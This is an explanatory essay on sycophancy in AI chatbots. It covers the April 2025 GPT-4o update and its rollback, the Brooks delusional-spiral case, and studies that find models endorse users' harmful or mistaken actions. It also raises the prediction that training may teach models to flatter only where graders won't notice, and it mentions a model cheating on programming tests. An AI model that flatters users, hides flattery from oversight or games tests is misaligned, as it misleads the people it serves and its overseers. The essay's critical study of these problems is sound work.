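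Developers can make $a$ larger by training the primary signal to penalize flattery even when two answers are otherwise equal. They may also be able to make $b$ smaller by changing who judges the answers. Schulman called this choice "important and understudied" in the remark Lambert quoted. Someone judging an answer to a stranger's question has less reason to be swayed by praise for the person who asked it. If Schulman is right, companies could reduce the pressure towards flattery without giving up human feedback.

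### Was it inevitable?

Users had been complaining about flattery before OpenAI added the thumbs reward. On 22 April, Crouse (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* that the 27 March update had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and mentioned Reddit threads on the subject with thousands of upvotes. Goedecke wrote that people had been making fun of the sycophancy of OpenAI's models "for months".

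In its first explanation, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as one of the ways it teaches its models, so it may already have used them in some other form. Even if it had not, the earlier complaints don't count against Shear. He blamed A/B tests, which OpenAI could have used to choose a more agreeable version without training on thumbs ratings.

Other companies' assistants also flattered users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five AI assistants from several companies on four kinds of free-form writing task. In one, the user said whether they liked a piece of writing before asking for comments on it. In another, the user questioned an answer the assistant had just given. All five assistants were consistently sycophantic.

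This is good evidence that the problem is general, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* is more cautious than Shear about its cause. Its summary says the behaviour is "likely driven in part" by flaws in human preferences, because people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a true one.

Some sycophancy may arise earlier in training, before RLHF. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that a model with no RLHF was about as sycophantic as models with a lot of it. *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* found no such sycophancy in OpenAI's models before they were trained as assistants, which suggests that it comes from the later stages. One possible explanation for the difference, raised in the discussion there, is that Perez and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to imitate a set of 14 conversations in which an assistant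 is always polite, helpful and accurate. If so, a model may become sycophantic partly by imitating a polite assistant, and taking users' approval out of the reward would not remove all of the flattery.

*On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* agrees with Shear. It calls sycophancy "a structural problem with RLHF" that developers can't easily patch, and recommends Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. One commenter objected that OpenAI already used a similar method, deliberative alignment, and still had the problem. Others replied that OpenAI had applied it to its o-series reasoning models and not to GPT-4o. Another commenter thought the important thing is what the AI judge evaluates, since a judge that predicts what people will like could learn that they like flattery.

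Anthropic, which developed Constitutional AI, has not eliminated sycophancy. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which Willison quoted on his blog, reported sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. Answers on both subjects are also hard to check, so the pattern fits the tipping-point calculation, though the figures don't establish the cause.

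Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford University's Trustworthy AI Research group, told Fortune that targeted changes might bring small improvements, but that fully addressing sycophancy would take "more substantial changes" to how companies develop and train models.

Shear was probably right that training or selecting for approval always creates some pressure towards flattery. But "inevitable" is too strong a word for the April update. OpenAI had released several earlier versions of GPT-4o without an outcry on this scale, and it returned users to a milder one within days. How flattering a model becomes depends on what else the company rewards and what it is willing to release.

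### Pressman's objection

In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, John Pressman, who writes about language models, said the post-mortem did not contain enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the episode was "a deployment booboo or a five alarm fire". He thought OpenAI and Anthropic, whose own model was cheating on programming tests, might be taking every reasonable precaution, or they might be "idiots". He called the first possibility the bad news, because it would mean that careful, competent people could still produce models like these. For the time being, he considered this lack of information a bigger problem than the behaviour itself.

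Mowshowitz replied that the lack of a sycophancy test and the decision to overrule testers were enough to judge the release. He conceded that outsiders knew less about how the model became sycophantic.

A serious mistake in the release process doesn't rule out a deeper problem in training, because better checks might only have kept a model with the same tendency from reaching the public. OpenAI hasn't published how heavily it weighted each reward signal, and those weights would help settle the question. If the weight on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was just above the level that causes sycophancy, OpenAI's method is fragile and a small change could cause the problem again. A weight far above that level would look more like carelessness.

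## Adler's tests and later evidence on whether the problem was fixed

People outside OpenAI could not see how heavily it had weighted its reward signals, but they could test the version of ChatGPT it had restored. Steven Adler had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, where his team checked, for example, whether ChatGPT could trick users into accepting insecure code or persuade them to vote a certain way. On 8 May, about ten days after the rollback began, he published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025).

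Adler thought OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but he wondered what they would have shown and feared that preventing misbehaviour might be "way harder than today's world can manage". So he tested ChatGPT himself. In the subtitle of his post about the tests, he called the results "extremely weird" and added, "We're a long way from making AI behave." The pseudonymous writer Gwern reprints the subtitle in the *'GPT-4 nonfiction' directory* on his website.

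A sycophancy test would have measured how often the model was sycophantic, but OpenAI would still have had to decide what rate was too high. The obvious comparison was with the March version. If OpenAI had required only that the April update be no more sycophantic than that version, it might have stopped the update but kept a model with a milder form of the same fault, much as it did with the rollback.

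### Flattery that isn't obvious

The day before the rollback, Adler told Fortune he was concerned that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed "so clearly" from the ones the company wanted it to have. In his view, nobody could fully solve the problem yet, because it is a side effect of how companies train models to be helpful and controllable. A developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic, he said, "might instead teach it 'don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious'".

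This could happen without any cunning on the model's part. Suppose an answer gains $b$ for pleasing the user and loses $c$ if a grader notices the flattery, which happens with probability $d$. On average, flattery pays whenever $b > dc$. Let $c$ be 1. Gushing praise might gain 0.3 and get caught nine times in ten, for a net loss of 0.6. Quietly taking the user's side might gain only 0.2 but get caught one time in ten, for a net gain of 0.1. Training would then remove the gushing and strengthen the quiet agreement, and a test that relied on the same grader would show a great improvement. (The numbers are invented.)

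Adler gave Goldman no experiment to support this, so in May 2025 it was a prediction. It implies that later evidence of less effusive language would not be enough to show that a model had stopped siding with its users.

### A conversation after the rollback

Adler later analysed a case that is directly relevant to the restored model. Over several weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, Allan Brooks, a Canadian, became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* dates this to May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update.

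Adler ran the transcript through classifiers, programs that label each message for a particular quality, which OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with MIT. Futurism reported that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness". Adler concluded that OpenAI could have flagged some of this behaviour as it happened (Fortune, 2025).

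This is good evidence that going back to the March version did not make ChatGPT safe for everyone. We can infer little from it about how often the restored model behaved this way, because Adler picked a conversation that had gone badly wrong. It also can't show whether the April update would have been any worse for Brooks.

The case also shows why a test made of single questions can miss the problem. OpenAI says its guardrails work less well in long conversations. Adler recommended that companies nudge users to start new chats more often and use AI to search conversations for dangerous ideas that a keyword search would miss. Mowshowitz's later essay *AI craziness mitigation efforts* called GPT-4o the biggest source of such problems, and its summary of Adler's advice also includes having support staff on call. Most of these measures catch problems after a model is in use, which makes sense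 if one doubts that training can instil exactly the right values.

### Eleven models and a Reddit forum

The broadest evidence on whether flattery was unique to OpenAI came in March 2026, when *Science* published *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and seven publicly downloadable models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

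Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure what they called social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you".

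They counted the answers that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do ($A$) and the answers that explicitly did not ($N$), and calculated an endorsement rate, $A/(A+N)$. They used another language model to sort the answers and checked its labels against human ones.

People endorsed the user's action in 39% of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. Cheng and colleagues write that the models did so 48% more, which they plot as a difference from the human rate, not a ratio. That would put the models at about 87%. The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", is probably also a difference in percentage points.

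They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, describes someone who left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park without bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for having looked for a bin. The popular answer on Reddit was that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home.

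On a third set, of 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the average endorsement rate was 47%.

The human rate of 0% on the Reddit posts results from how the researchers selected the posts, and individual readers would have disagreed more. A model answering at random would also endorse about half of the posts, so the 51% alone isn't enough to tell flattery from poor judgement. Flattery is the better explanation given the advice questions, where the models leaned heavily towards approval and people did not. But the rate for those questions leaves out every answer that took no clear side, so for the median model it covers only 885 of the 3,027 questions, or about 29%.

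Even with those reservations, it is hard to argue that sycophancy was a fault of one company's update. The 11 models came from seven companies with different data and methods, and most of those companies had no part in OpenAI's decision to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the April update with the versions before and after it, so their study does not show how much worse that update was.

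The experiments also did not vary how the models were trained. A reply published in Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, describes sycophancy as "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference", which is close to Shear's position. That is a reasonable interpretation of the results, but the experiments did not test it. The reply also notes that questions about method remain.

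David Rozado, who studies bias in language models, found in *The Age of AI Flattery* that some models used flattery in around 10% of their responses and others in more than half. Newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to flatter more than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He suspected that developers were optimizing harder for user feedback. The wide differences between models also mean that developers' choices have a large effect, even if all developers face the same pressure.

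### Do people reward it?

Shear and Mowshowitz's argument depends on people preferring answers that flatter them. Cheng and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum. Reddit readers had ruled against the writer in all four, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest got a franker one.

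| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed source | 801 | up 43% | down 21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | up 25% | down 10% |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, but a single conversation still moved people's belief that they were right by about one point on the rating scale. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, the researchers suggested that this was partly because the sycophantic chatbot's replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and were less likely to address that person's point of view.

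People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. Each participant saw only one kind of reply and so judged it without a comparison, much as ChatGPT users do when they press thumbs-up. This supports the view that the thumbs signal and the A/B test both pushed OpenAI towards flattery. But participants reported only their intentions, and nobody tracked whether they came back. OpenAI's A/B test, in which users of the April update were more likely to return daily, is better evidence on that point.

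The experiment on tone is relevant to Adler's prediction. Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human style and others in a neutral, machine-like one, while keeping the content the same. The style made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," Lee told O'Brien. A company could therefore remove the emoji and exclamation marks, and satisfy the people who complained in April, without fixing the more harmful part of the behaviour.

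Telling people the reply came from an AI did not weaken its effect either. The effect was stronger for participants who thought the adviser was objective. This fits Romero's earlier argument that people want praise they can believe is honest, although the result concerns how much flattery persuades people, not how much they enjoy it.

Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy doubt that sycophancy is always harmful. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo that distinguishes two kinds. In numerical sycophancy, the model shifts its answer from the facts towards the user's belief. If the evidence points to sales of 100 units and the user hopes for 200, the model might forecast 150. Verbal sycophancy is the reassurance and flattery around an answer, whatever the answer is.

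Raux compares verbal sycophancy to the tact of a friend, whose advice may be easier to take when given kindly. The team suggests that an unsure new employee might benefit from more encouragement, while an experienced manager might want none. They plan to measure sycophancy in leading models, then expose people to different levels of it and see whether those people make better or worse decisions. The work is still under way and has no results on whether encouragement helps.

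The proposal is compatible with the Science study, in which a warm tone did no measurable damage by itself. Flattery is harder to defend when it changes the substance of advice, as it did in many of the notorious April replies. The MIT team also focused on factual and financial decisions, so its results may not apply to someone asking who was at fault in a quarrel.

### Can companies reduce it?

OpenAI says GPT-5, released in August 2025, is less sycophantic than its predecessors. GPT-5 also has a router that can send sensitive questions to a safer model. Adler thought this resembled one of his recommendations. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports the improvement as OpenAI's claim and leaves open how well it protects people like Brooks.

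Anthropic used an automatic classifier in its 2026 study of personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, according to the results Willison quoted. This rate can't be compared with the 51% in the Reddit test, because Anthropic looked at real conversations with Claude, in many of which the user was presumably not in the wrong, while Cheng and colleagues chose only disputes that the user had lost. Anthropic's rates were also much higher for relationships and spirituality, so a company that judged its progress by the average could miss a failure on those subjects.

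Adler has warned about relying on companies' figures at all, writing that companies "tend to share information that suggests they are on top of mental health ...", in a post that Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes. In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on troubling conversations. Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified those conversations, and that it had warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". Outsiders can't use such figures to tell whether a model has improved or the definition has changed.

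Independent researchers have found some ways to reduce sycophancy without retraining a model. O'Brien reports that the UK's AI Security Institute showed in a working paper that a chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. Daniel Khashabi of Johns Hopkins University, whose group also studied how people phrase their prompts, said that "the more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is", which would make the problem worst for users who are already convinced.

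Cheng suggested that developers could instruct a chatbot to challenge people more, perhaps by opening its answer with "Wait a minute". She also thought they might have to retrain their systems to favour different answers. Retraining is more expensive, but OpenAI's experience with the system prompt in April is a reason to prefer it.

OpenAI also has to keep its users when it makes a model less flattering. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users were furious, and within about 24 hours the company announced it would bring GPT-4o back, according to Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel*. By then the press had been writing about GPT-4o's flattery for more than three months. Romero had expected people to resent flattery once they saw through it, but these users either did not notice the flattery or did not mind it.

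The protest is weaker evidence about flattery than the experiments. People may have missed GPT-4o's writing style or the habits they had built around it, and those who complained were a small and unusually attached group of ChatGPT users. They were also asking for the milder GPT-4o that OpenAI had kept, not the version it withdrew in April. But their reaction shows that a company can lose goodwill immediately when it makes a model less agreeable, while the benefits to users' judgement appear slowly and are hard to measure. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT for another six months.
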